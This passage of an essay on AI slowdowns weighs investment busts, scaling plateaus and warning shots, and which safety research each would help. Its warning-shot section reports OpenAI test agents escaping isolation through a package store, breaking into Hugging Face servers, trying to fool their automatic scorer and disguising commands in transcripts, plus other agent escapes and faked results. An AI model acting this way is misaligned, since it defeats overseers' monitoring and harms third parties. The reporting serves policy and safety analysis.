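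Companies would also keep the chips they already had, which would reduce the effect. The table below gives the total stock of compute, assuming that both 40 per cent rates had held for many years and that no chips wear out. It also gives the result in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that training gets a constant share of the stock and that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

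| Spending on new chips | Total compute after three years | Points a year if compute explains all progress | Points a year if compute explains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising by 40% a year | 7.5 times as much | 14 | 14 |
| Stops rising | 4.0 times as much | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 2.5 times as much | 6.3 | 10.2 |

On these assumptions, an end to growth in spending would not by itself slow progress much. UBS, which does not expect a collapse, already forecasts spending growth of only 7 per cent in 2028. Even if spending halved, progress would continue at between 45 and 73 per cent of its current rate over the first three years.

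The calculation probably understates the effect of a severe bust. Companies short of cash would give more of their chips to paying customers and fewer to training, and some might cancel their largest runs. Algorithmic research would also suffer, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. A bust would therefore have to cut training budgets, and not only share prices, to slow frontier AI for years.

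### The telecom bust as an analogy

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they had expected. Their share prices collapsed from 2000, and large companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. WorldCom re-emerged as MCI, which Verizon later bought. The cable stayed in the ground, and other companies used the cheap capacity for services such as video streaming.

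JM Financial sees a parallel with the dot-com boom in the way suppliers now finance their customers. Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, so trouble at OpenAI could spread to Nvidia. Investment is also high. According to Jefferies, American investment in software and information processing reached 5.35 per cent of GDP in September, above its previous peak of 4.46 per cent in December 2000.

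The clearest difference is that customers are using the new capacity, whereas much of the fibre lay idle for years. Google's cloud revenue, for example, grew by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter. Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* (2026) reports that optimists consider the companies behind today's demand more solid than dot-com startups, which had hardly any revenue. But profits fell after 2000, and current forecasts of rising profits depend on the boom continuing.

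AI chips also lose value much faster than fibre. If a bust lasted two years, most existing chips would still be useful, and a recovery could begin with a large stock of cheap compute. After ten years the chips would be obsolete, and mainly the buildings and power connections would still be useful.

### How each could cause the other

UBS says it would reconsider its spending forecasts if ever larger investments stopped producing comparable improvements in AI, so a plateau could cause a bust. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. One poor model is not a plateau, but the episode shows how quickly sales can stall when a new model falls short.

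A bust could in turn prolong a plateau. When a method stops producing gains, researchers need to try many alternatives, and most will fail. A company that has just lost its investors can afford fewer of those experiments.

Cheap models could cause a bust even if the technology kept improving. If customers decide that a cheaper model is good enough, Anthropic and OpenAI will earn less from their best models and may cut spending on compute. Investors already worry about this. AI shares fell in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a lower-cost model.

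Those cheap models would continue to spread after a bust. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount before anyone knows how well it will work, while running a finished model costs far less and can earn money immediately. In the Centre for Future Generations scenario, companies shrink their best models to run on phones and laptops, and free alternatives keep prices low. The slowdown therefore does little to prevent misuse. In one of the scenario's two endings, a last huge training run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and hackers use the published model after someone removes its safeguards.

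Deliberate efforts to slow AI can also frighten investors. After Amodei called for slower development in September, AI and chip shares fell around the world, though chip shares recovered within about a week. Regulation that seemed likely to slow AI permanently might have a more lasting effect.

A plateau and a bust can cause each other, so adding their probabilities would double-count futures in which both happen. If, over the next ten years, a plateau has a 15 per cent chance, a bust has a 25 per cent chance, and a plateau would come with a bust 60 per cent of the time, then the chance of both is 9 per cent and the chance of at least one is 15 + 25 − 9 = 31 per cent. The 25 per cent is the naive rate from the two AI winters, and the 15 and 60 per cent are guesses.

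### What published forecasts imply

Analysts mostly describe the risk of a bust in words rather than probabilities. If UBS considers delays and consolidation more likely than a collapse, it must put the chance of a collapse below 50 per cent, but the figure could be anywhere in that range. The closest published numbers for a plateau are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which don't give the chance that progress will plateau.

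The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. That implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60 per cent chance of AGI later or never. Only part of that 60 per cent can reflect belief in a plateau. The Institute's definition of AGI is so demanding that capabilities could improve steadily for a long time before AI met it, and wars, laws and investment busts could also delay AGI.

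Forethought makes the same distinction for a shorter forecast. If AI research becomes fully automated only in 2035, the reason may be a brief AI winter after the current approach reached its limits, or it may be steady but slower progress. A low probability of very fast progress doesn't imply a plateau either. Ege Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is compatible with the index continuing to rise by 14 points every year.

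Very long forecasts are harder to reconcile with that trend. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by more than 330 points by 2050, about 17 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone who still expects no AGI by then must believe that the index's growth will slow, or that the index doesn't measure something essential, such as the ability to learn from experience. If the first belief accounted for a third of the 60 per cent, the chance of a lasting plateau at some time before 2050 would be 20 per cent, and the chance of one in the next few years would be much lower.

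Over the next two or three years, a bust looks more likely than a plateau. Share prices, OpenAI's sales and the cloud companies' cash flow have all weakened, while progress in AI capabilities had not slowed when last measured. But a plateau would be more likely to last, because investors can return as soon as they see a profit, while nobody can plan when a better method will be discovered.

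## Slowdowns that follow a warning shot

Many people in AI safety expect a slowdown to start with a warning shot, an accident that frightens governments and companies into stopping, rather than with a market crash or a technical limit. OpenAI's agents caused an alarming incident in July 2026, but more than four months later it had slowed AI development very little.

### What counts as a warning shot

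An incident is a warning shot if people can see the harm or danger, if the incident bears clearly on the risk in question (here, that AI systems escape human control), and if someone who sees the connection can still act. A failure that nobody notices doesn't qualify, and neither does a takeover that has already succeeded. Fraud committed with a chatbot is a warning about misuse, which is a different risk.

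An incident can meet all three conditions without slowing AI development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues for an immediate halt, uses a stricter test to identify incidents that would lead to effective action. Those incidents would also have to be sudden and unexpected, turn people against further AI development, and happen when a workable policy is ready.

The writer Gwern doubts that the idea of a warning shot is useful. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes his objection that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was reacting to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person can see a warning where another sees a minor, easily fixed bug. This objection doesn't make the definition wrong, but it means that engineers can see an incident as a warning shot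 when senators don't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several of the company's models could exploit weaknesses in software. The tests ran on isolated virtual computers, and each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to work alone. The agents got around both restrictions by using an internal store of software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

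Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their tests. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised one command as another.

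The attack clearly meets the condition of visible danger, at least for people who follow AI, but most of the public lost nothing. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares earlier cyberattacks and finds that those that disrupt daily life make a deeper impression. Americans noticed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline because they had to queue for petrol, while people outside the security community soon forgot the technically more advanced attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

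People disagree about whether the attack shows a loss of control over AI. Cotra considers it more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. Kokotajlo also treats the attack as a real loss of control. The milder reading is that the agents were only trying too hard to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both readings can be true, because an AI can escape control without wanting to do harm, but the milder one makes the attack easier to dismiss.

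People were able to respond, but they started late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs. One internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.

Safety researchers and OpenAI saw the attack as a warning shot, and OpenAI used that term. Lawmakers saw it as a warning about several different dangers.

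### What changed in the following months

Members of Congress reacted within days. By 23 July, a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models was public (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Dozens of public interest groups then asked Congress to investigate. According to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, one Republican congressman used the attack to argue for more money for the government's AI testing centre. A Democrat urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill, after Anthropic reported that its own models had also broken out of test environments.

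Most of the later proposals concerned security and liability. In September, two House members introduced a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Senator Bernie Sanders made the most direct attempt at a slowdown, announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Business Standard, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*).

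California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general accused the company of building agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The state wants civil penalties and a court order. The order could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models but would not necessarily delay the models.

By 1 December, Congress was still revising the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new draft would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The attack can't explain all of this, since many people object to data centres for other reasons.

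Almost all of the measurable slowdown therefore came from OpenAI's pauses. If its largest training run was ready to start on 20 July, when the company connected the attack to its agents, it was delayed by 39 days. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because OpenAI was also worried about the abilities of its next model, and its competitors kept working. The company still launched GPT-6 in September. The attack may contribute to a law in 2027, but so far it has delayed AI development by at most a few weeks.

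### How nuclear accidents slowed nuclear power

Nuclear power has had three famous accidents, and some countries responded with slowdowns that lasted decades.

| Accident | Country | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | United States | The regulator stopped issuing operating licences | About a year |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Sweden | After a 1980 referendum, parliament planned to close all reactors by 2010 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010, with most still running |
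| Chernobyl, 1986 | Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power, and the last reactors closed by 1990 | More than 35 years so far |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet Union | Engineers modified reactors of the same type | The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Japan | All reactors had shut down by May 2012 | Nearly two years without any nuclear power from 2013, and fewer than half of the reactors restarted within a decade |
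| Fukushima, 2011 | Germany | Eight of 17 reactors closed at once | Permanently; the last three closed in 2023 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | China | The government suspended approvals of new plants | About 19 months |

The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area. American utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the following years, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They also finished many reactors already under construction, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The slowdown in new projects took more than a decade to show up in the number of working reactors. AI training runs take only months,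 so halting new ones would affect capabilities much sooner.

Countries differed partly because of what people already thought. Italy and Germany had strong anti-nuclear movements, and Germany had passed a law to phase out its reactors years before Fukushima, though it had later extended the deadline. In both countries, the accident gave an existing campaign the votes it needed. France had little coal or gas of its own and kept building after Chernobyl. China needed electricity for a fast-growing economy and resumed approvals after inspecting its plants and revising its safety plans. Governments could also decide that an accident had little to do with their own reactors, as when Western officials pointed out that their countries didn't use Chernobyl's design.

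Japan's slowdown lasted because a new regulator had to approve each reactor restart under stricter rules, and local governments usually had to agree. An AI pause that ends automatically after 60 days lets development resume without similar approval.

Chernobyl also led to two international treaties within five months. They required countries to report accidents and made it easier to send help, but did not limit reactors. States could act quickly because the radiation had crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty. Fukushima received the same severity rating but led only to a voluntary international plan.

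These cases are the best evidence that an accident can cause a slowdown of ten years or more. They are weaker evidence that an accident can cause a worldwide slowdown, because the countries that stopped longest could not prevent others from continuing. The United States and China currently treat AI much as France and China treated nuclear power, as too important to give up.

### From an incident to a long slowdown

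People who expect a warning shot to bring a long slowdown assume that a serious incident comes early enough, that people connect it to the right danger, that their concern lasts, that they respond by slowing AI down, and that the slowdown goes on for years. If each of these five assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is 8 per cent.

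One reason to expect an early incident is that AI agents already misbehave often. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the most dangerous agents might be the hardest to catch. The agents in July were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to fool people. Cotra isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

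Even people who see a serious incident may conclude that developers can patch the fault. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in its public products made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. But patches may fail. California's complaint, which no court has tested, describes another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Kokotajlo's worry about hidden faults also applies, since developers can only patch faults they have noticed.

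Some sceptics expect that even a major disaster would hardly change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that incidents killing 100,000 people or causing $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. People who had lived through such a disaster might react more strongly than they predicted.

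Concern can also fade as people get used to frequent incidents, especially if most do no harm. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. *The AI Safety community* notes that campaigners may seem to be crying wolf if they demand action after every small incident, but may act too late if they wait for a large one. So far, concern has not faded in Washington, where further incidents, a researcher's resignation and an election kept the subject under discussion for more than four months.

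Officials may then write rules for the wrong danger. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, published tests in which four popular AI systems gave investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. The incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee responded by promising an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Better filters to keep terrorists from using AI would be useful, but they would not stop an AI from escaping its developer.

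A misuse incident could still cause the right kind of slowdown for the wrong reason. At a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus, forecasters and experts imagined terrorists using AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leading to a treaty that bans very large training runs. In their scenario, though, only a few organisations can build frontier models and China is at least five years behind, whereas its real lag is a year at most.

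Fear can even speed up research. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to spend far more on its own research. An AI-assisted cyberattack by a foreign state could have the same effect, because governments would want better AI for defence. After hackers used Claude in a cyber operation, Anthropic similarly argued that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defenders.

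The nuclear record supports the last premise, that the slowdown would last for years, only where the harm was severe and people had an acceptable alternative. Germany could burn coal and Japan could import gas. A company or country that stopped developing frontier AI could keep using older models, but it would worry about being overtaken.

### Research that is ready when people are paying attention

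After an incident, officials and companies look for measures to adopt but have little time to develop them. International action to protect the ozone layer shows how much preparation can help. When scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had been working on substitutes for the damaging gases. Governments signed a binding agreement two years later.

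OpenAI's response in 2026 followed this pattern on a small scale. Before the attack, it monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that went wrong. It found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Within weeks, it required this monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools.

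Automatic shutdown was less advanced. In August, OpenAI described it as a goal for severe cases, and it was still unfinished when the escape happened. According to California's complaint, the company detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until people stepped in.

A simple model shows how quickly the value of unfinished work falls. Suppose that serious incidents occur at random, once every two years on average, and that the first one opens a window of six months. A project that needs t more years will be ready before that window closes with probability

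P = e^(−0.5(t − 0.5)), for t of at least half a year

| Work remaining | Chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|
| Six months | 100% |
| One year | 78% |
| Three years | 29% |
| Ten years | 0.9% |

A finished safeguard that would cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point is then a better choice than one that would cut it by 3 points but needs three more years, because the delay reduces the second safeguard's value to 0.86 points. The model undervalues safeguards that need more time if later incidents open new windows, as they seem to have done in 2026, and overvalues them if people grow used to such incidents.

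Incident analysis also suits this period. The METR and Redwood investigation appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure and changed what people knew about the agents' motives. The investigators discovered the attempts to tamper with transcripts only on their second-to-last day, which suggests that a team with better tools or more time might find more. METR wants outside experts to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Researchers can prepare the methods and legal agreements before the next incident. They can also ask companies and governments to agree in advance on which events would require a pause, so that nobody has to decide this during a crisis.

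Agent theory and full interpretability have little to offer in such a short window, apart from a research plan. Their value depends on whether the window leads to a slowdown of many years. If it does, the safeguard that needed three more years would be finished during the slowdown and would be worth 3 points, compared with 1 for the other safeguard. People doing slow research therefore depend on others having a good proposal for a long slowdown ready when the incident happens. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this preparation could have high leverage because the default response might go well or badly.

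An incident also attracts money and people, which reduces the value of most earlier work. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers grows to 5,000, and each doubling of the field adds the same amount of progress. An extra researcher then contributes one-fifth as much as before, and the newcomers would soon have done much of the early researchers' work anyway. Work that guides the newcomers is an exception. If a good set of tests or a clear list of unsolved problems makes 4,000 new people 1 per cent more productive, it adds the equivalent of 40 researchers' work each year.

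## How the cause of a slowdown decides which research it helps

Two slowdowns of the same length can affect the same project very differently, because extra time helps researchers only if they still have the resources their work requires. A treaty might bring agent theorists their first large government grants, while a stock market crash could put them out of work.

All safety research needs money and people, and much of it needs compute. Some also needs access to strong models, to study them or to use them in the work. Someone who can act on the results, such as a developer or a regulator, then has to adopt them.

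### What each kind of slowdown leaves researchers

| Input | Coordinated halt | Regulatory brake | Scaling plateau | Investment bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Probably rises, mostly from governments | Companies spend more on passing safety tests | Little change unless investors leave | Falls |
| People | More, as some capabilities researchers switch | Somewhat more at the regulated companies | Little change | Fewer jobs, though hiring gets easier |
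| Compute | Plenty, unless data centres have to close | Little change | Grows and gets cheaper | Cheap chips, but less money to use them |
| Access to strong models | Existing models remain, with few or no new ones | Developers have models that outsiders may not see | Widens as competitors catch up | Free models remain, but access to the best may cost more |
| Help from AI systems | Stays at the old level, or rises slowly under a cap | Continues inside companies | Improves little | Improves slowly |
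| Interest in adopting results | High | High for whatever the law requires | Low, since the danger seems further off | Low, since companies are cutting costs |

These entries are based on how each slowdown works, and only the bust column has much historical evidence to support it. The halt column is the least certain because it depends so heavily on the treaty's terms. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, compares four options. In the one it recommends, nearly all frontier research is public, and anyone can rent compute in the research data centres, experiment on half-trained models and see the results of other people's experiments. A second, more secretive option keeps the researchers and computers on a guarded site, from which auditors send out edited reports. A third also stops the researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. The fourth bans all AI research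 that needs a lot of compute.

Full openness would help outside safety researchers most. The supplement says that only a small fraction of the people qualified to do alignment research can currently work with the latest models and evidence. On a guarded site, the few people inside would have to find every mistake themselves.

A strong model can exist for months while most researchers learn very little about it. On the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee described how the group gathered information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact what it published. For months, only a small team within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When the team could finally talk to more experts, many new considerations came up. If a halt left these arrangements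 unchanged, the models would still exist, but most researchers would still lack access to them.

Regulation that slows AI development creates demand for research that helps companies satisfy the regulator. If a company cannot release a model until a regulator accepts its safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough), the company has good reason to pay for tests and monitoring, but little reason to pay for a theory of agents that the regulator never asks about.

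### How the five agendas would fare

Agent theory needs little besides salaries. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says that compute is basically useless for work like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and will probably remain so for a few decades. Theory could therefore continue through any of the four slowdowns, much as research on Bayesian networks did through the second AI winter. But a bust that brought down technology shares could reduce theorists' funding, because much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology.

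Interpretability researchers need strong models, enough compute to run them, and engineers. A halt that keeps data centres open would suit them well. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a team that half understands one model soon has to start on another. During a halt, thousands of people could study the same few models for years. A plateau would have a similar effect and also make the models cheaper. A bust would be worse, because companies short of cash might charge more for access or stop offering the internal details this research requires. Researchers could use models that anyone can download instead, but these are usually weaker than the best ones.

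Safety engineering gains most from a slowdown caused by regulation, since developers must meet the regulator's standard before they can continue. It would keep some of its value if development halted, because companies would still have to protect existing models from theft and misuse.

Verification technology is most valuable before and during a halt. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the interview with Kokotajlo, report that the hardware might add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, so cost is a smaller obstacle than lack of demand. In a plateau there is no agreed limit to check, and governments that think AI has stalled have little reason to negotiate one. AI systems could help a great deal with this research. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary of another supplement to Plan A, suggests using them to design monitoring hardware and search for hidden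 projects. Much of this work is easy to check, for example by having one team attack a device another team has built.

Other research also depends on this kind of slowdown. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, says that many of its proposals are relevant only if something like Plan A has massively slowed AI development.

Genetic enhancement relies on biology laboratories, so an AI bust or plateau would hardly affect the resources it needs. Its main constraint is still time. Kokotajlo, who left enhancement out of his team's scenario for a full shutdown, thinks it would be very unlikely to reach most people even within 60 years. He also worries that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The commenter he was answering thought a smarter population would be more likely to recognise the danger and restrain the few who wanted to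 race.

According to the roadmap, whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, is more viable in the time available. The roadmap gives a very uncertain estimate that this would take three to five years of work with powerful AI systems and perhaps trillions of dollars. If a halt began before such systems existed, researchers would not have the AI help that this schedule depends on.

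### When a new kind of AI replaces the old one

If a better method ends a plateau, it may produce a very different kind of AI. Safety research on the old kind could then lose much of its value.

Work on monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, is at risk because it depends on models that reason in words. Researchers worry about a design they call neuralese, in which a model would reason in streams of numbers instead. All four companies in METR's report said they did not use such designs. But the transparency supplement argues that each company has an incentive to investigate neuralese, since a competitor might do so first. That incentive would grow if a plateau made companies desperate for a new method.

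Full interpretability faces the same risk. Suppose it would cut takeover risk by 3 percentage points if today's kind of neural network remained in use, but by only 0.5 points if something else replaced it. Suppose agent theory would cut takeover risk by 1.5 points either way. If q is the chance of a replacement, interpretability is worth 3 − 2.5q points on average, and theory is the better choice when q is above 60 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that theory keeps its full value is generous.

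Theory can become obsolete too, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay against pausing AI. She wrote that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly assumed programmers would write an AI's values by hand, whereas modern systems learn them from huge amounts of human text. She also thought that a research programme Stuart Russell began in 2016, in which an AI treats human preferences as something to discover, had proved mostly irrelevant to modern AI. A commenter objected that Bostrom's central argument did not depend on hand-written values and that his book discusses learning them. Still, people who do theory during a plateau would again be guessing what the next kind of AI will look like.

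### Belrose's argument that a pause would starve alignment research

Belrose's larger claim was that alignment research would stagnate during a pause. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers need to observe how an AI behaves, correct it and observe again. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, the strongest they had at the time. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 well and found it hard to imagine it being much more aligned. Further years of work on it would therefore reveal little about the problems of stronger models.

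She also considered alignment and capabilities almost inseparable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, made models better behaved and more useful. A ban on capabilities research could therefore stop alignment research too. Regulators might also delay safety projects while they checked whether the results could make AI more powerful.

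Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mainly on theory. She thought this theory did very little to show how to align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become accepted because no experiment could refute them.

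Belrose also had other reasons to oppose a pause, including compute overhang and the danger that a world government set up to enforce it would become a permanent tyranny. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2 per cent, so on her view even a productive pause could achieve little. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent could accept much of her argument about feedback and still want a pause.

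Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, shares her optimism about trial and error. He thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. He believes this will continue because AI improves smoothly, so no single new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If one does, developers may not get a second attempt.

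### Replies to Belrose

Many readers answered that researchers still had much to learn from the models they had. One guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses in alignment and interpretability, or about five years of work. Belrose told another critic that she did not literally expect a return to pure theory, only much lower-quality research. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the returns from studying a fixed set of models would diminish. Those returns would hardly diminish in a six-month pause, but they might after ten years.

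Critics also questioned her account of the history, pointing out that very few people worked on alignment before 2020 and that they didn't know what kind of AI they were preparing for. Either fact could explain the slow progress, even if researchers had enough feedback. An interpretability researcher in the discussion agreed with her about the contrast, saying that one year of current progress was worth more than ten years of the research done before 2018. But researchers in a pause would still have the models that made this progress possible, so the contrast is weak evidence of how they would fare.

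Another reply is that a halt can exempt safety work. Amodei's proposed waiting period does this, and a treaty could do the same for small experiments. Researchers could also keep using "model organisms", which are existing models that they deliberately misalign to see how easily misalignment arises and to test ways to remove it. This provides feedback without a stronger model, although a fault created on purpose may differ from one that appears by itself. Exemptions would be hard to police because, as Belrose pointed out, the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

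Finally, some questions can't be settled by experiment, or at least not safely. Researchers can't let a superintelligence escape human control to see whether it would still behave well. They have to rely on indirect evidence and theory, which would both remain available during a halt. Belrose thought that people who predict a completely new danger must give a good reason why nobody could handle it when it arose, since otherwise any imagined threat could justify stopping. Her demand is fair, but it doesn't show that theorists would make no progress during a halt.

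The size of the first advance in AI models after a halt may matter more than the halt itself. Suppose a safety method has a 75 per cent chance of still working on the next generation of models. Researchers can find and fix each failure if developers advance one generation at a time, but the method has only a 42 per cent chance of working (0.75³) if developers jump three generations without testing it in between. Ending a halt in small steps would therefore restore most of the feedback that Belrose wanted to protect.

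### What the models of 2026 change

Belrose's belief that the best available model was already well aligned is much harder to hold after the attack on Hugging Face. If development halted today, researchers would have many real examples of dangerous behaviour to explain, whereas GPT-4 provided few.

The attack also supports part of her argument. Nobody could have observed 700 cooperating agents in GPT-4, so a halt in 2023 would have postponed the discovery of this problem. A halt now might delay the discovery of faults that appear only in stronger models.

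Existing models can also do more of the research than GPT-4 could, although the studies by Chen, Kirgis and their colleagues suggest that these models still need a clear score to work towards. If AI development halted at the present level, researchers would therefore still have useful help from models with safety engineering and parts of interpretability, but less with agent theory.

The alignment roadmap considers a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors and can pause only briefly. It recommends that the company usually wait to pause until its AI systems can take over safety research, because they would then do more work per month and be more relevant to study. But the company might lose control of those systems before then. The roadmap accepts some of this risk and says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan.

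Eli Lifland, who helped write Plan A, makes a related case for letting capabilities rise slowly during an international deal. He argues that if the deal collapsed after three years, researchers would have got much more work from improving AI systems than from unchanged ones. One critic answered that AI systems are not gaining the abilities that limit alignment research. If so, pausing later adds danger without giving researchers much more help.

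### Problems that remain after alignment

In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens argues that a slowdown may matter even more for problems outside alignment. He lists eight, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and animals, mass unemployment, the gradual loss of human influence, and serious moral error. Most research projects address only one of them, but he thinks failure on any one could be catastrophic.

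A calculation illustrates his point. Suppose that people must solve all eight problems and have an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each. Their chance of solving all eight is 0.4 per cent. A research programme that solved one problem would raise this to only 0.8 per cent, while a long pause that increased the chance for each problem to 80 per cent would raise it to 17 per cent. The problems are probably not independent, though, and people who think humanity could recover from some of these failures will find the comparison less persuasive.

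Dickens thinks the case for a pause is in one way stronger for these problems than for alignment. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they mostly ignore these problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on some of them. He thinks the case is weaker in another way, because most people don't care much about subjects such as the welfare of AI systems or wild animals and might not use the extra time to study them.

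So what's missing is mainly interest and a willingness to act on the answers. Dickens points out that almost all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. A plateau or a bust would give philosophers time without giving anyone a new reason to listen to them. A halt might do better, because governments would have to decide what should happen before development could resume.

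He considers using AI to answer the philosophical questions but expects AI systems to become good at AI research before they become good at philosophy. Nobody knows how to score philosophy at the highest level, so developers can't easily train for it. If AI systems speed up their own development first, superintelligence may arrive before the questions are answered. One option is to develop roughly human-level AI, stop there and use it to work on these problems. But this also requires a pause, when companies would be especially reluctant to accept one.

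A commenter replied that if humans can solve these problems, human-level AI can too, and that superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people. Dickens's factory-farming example is a partial answer, because an AI that does what its users want may know the right answer and still not act on it. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of Kokotajlo's team conceded that philosophically competent AI may be very difficult to build and may not arrive by default. Plan A relies on many people having access to roughly human-level AI for years and hopefully making progress in that time.

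Another commenter, who studies inequality and the concentration of power, wants a global pause but doesn't know how to help bring one about. That is a sensible reason to keep doing direct research, because even if a pause can be worth far more than any single project, working toward one can be a poor choice for someone who can't make it more likely.

### When frontier training stops but algorithmic research continues

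The hardest slowdown to plan for is one that halts the largest training runs while researchers continue to publish better algorithms. Safety researchers would still have their money, existing models and probably plenty of compute. But the halt would also let the field develop a new kind of AI that nobody was allowed to build at full size.

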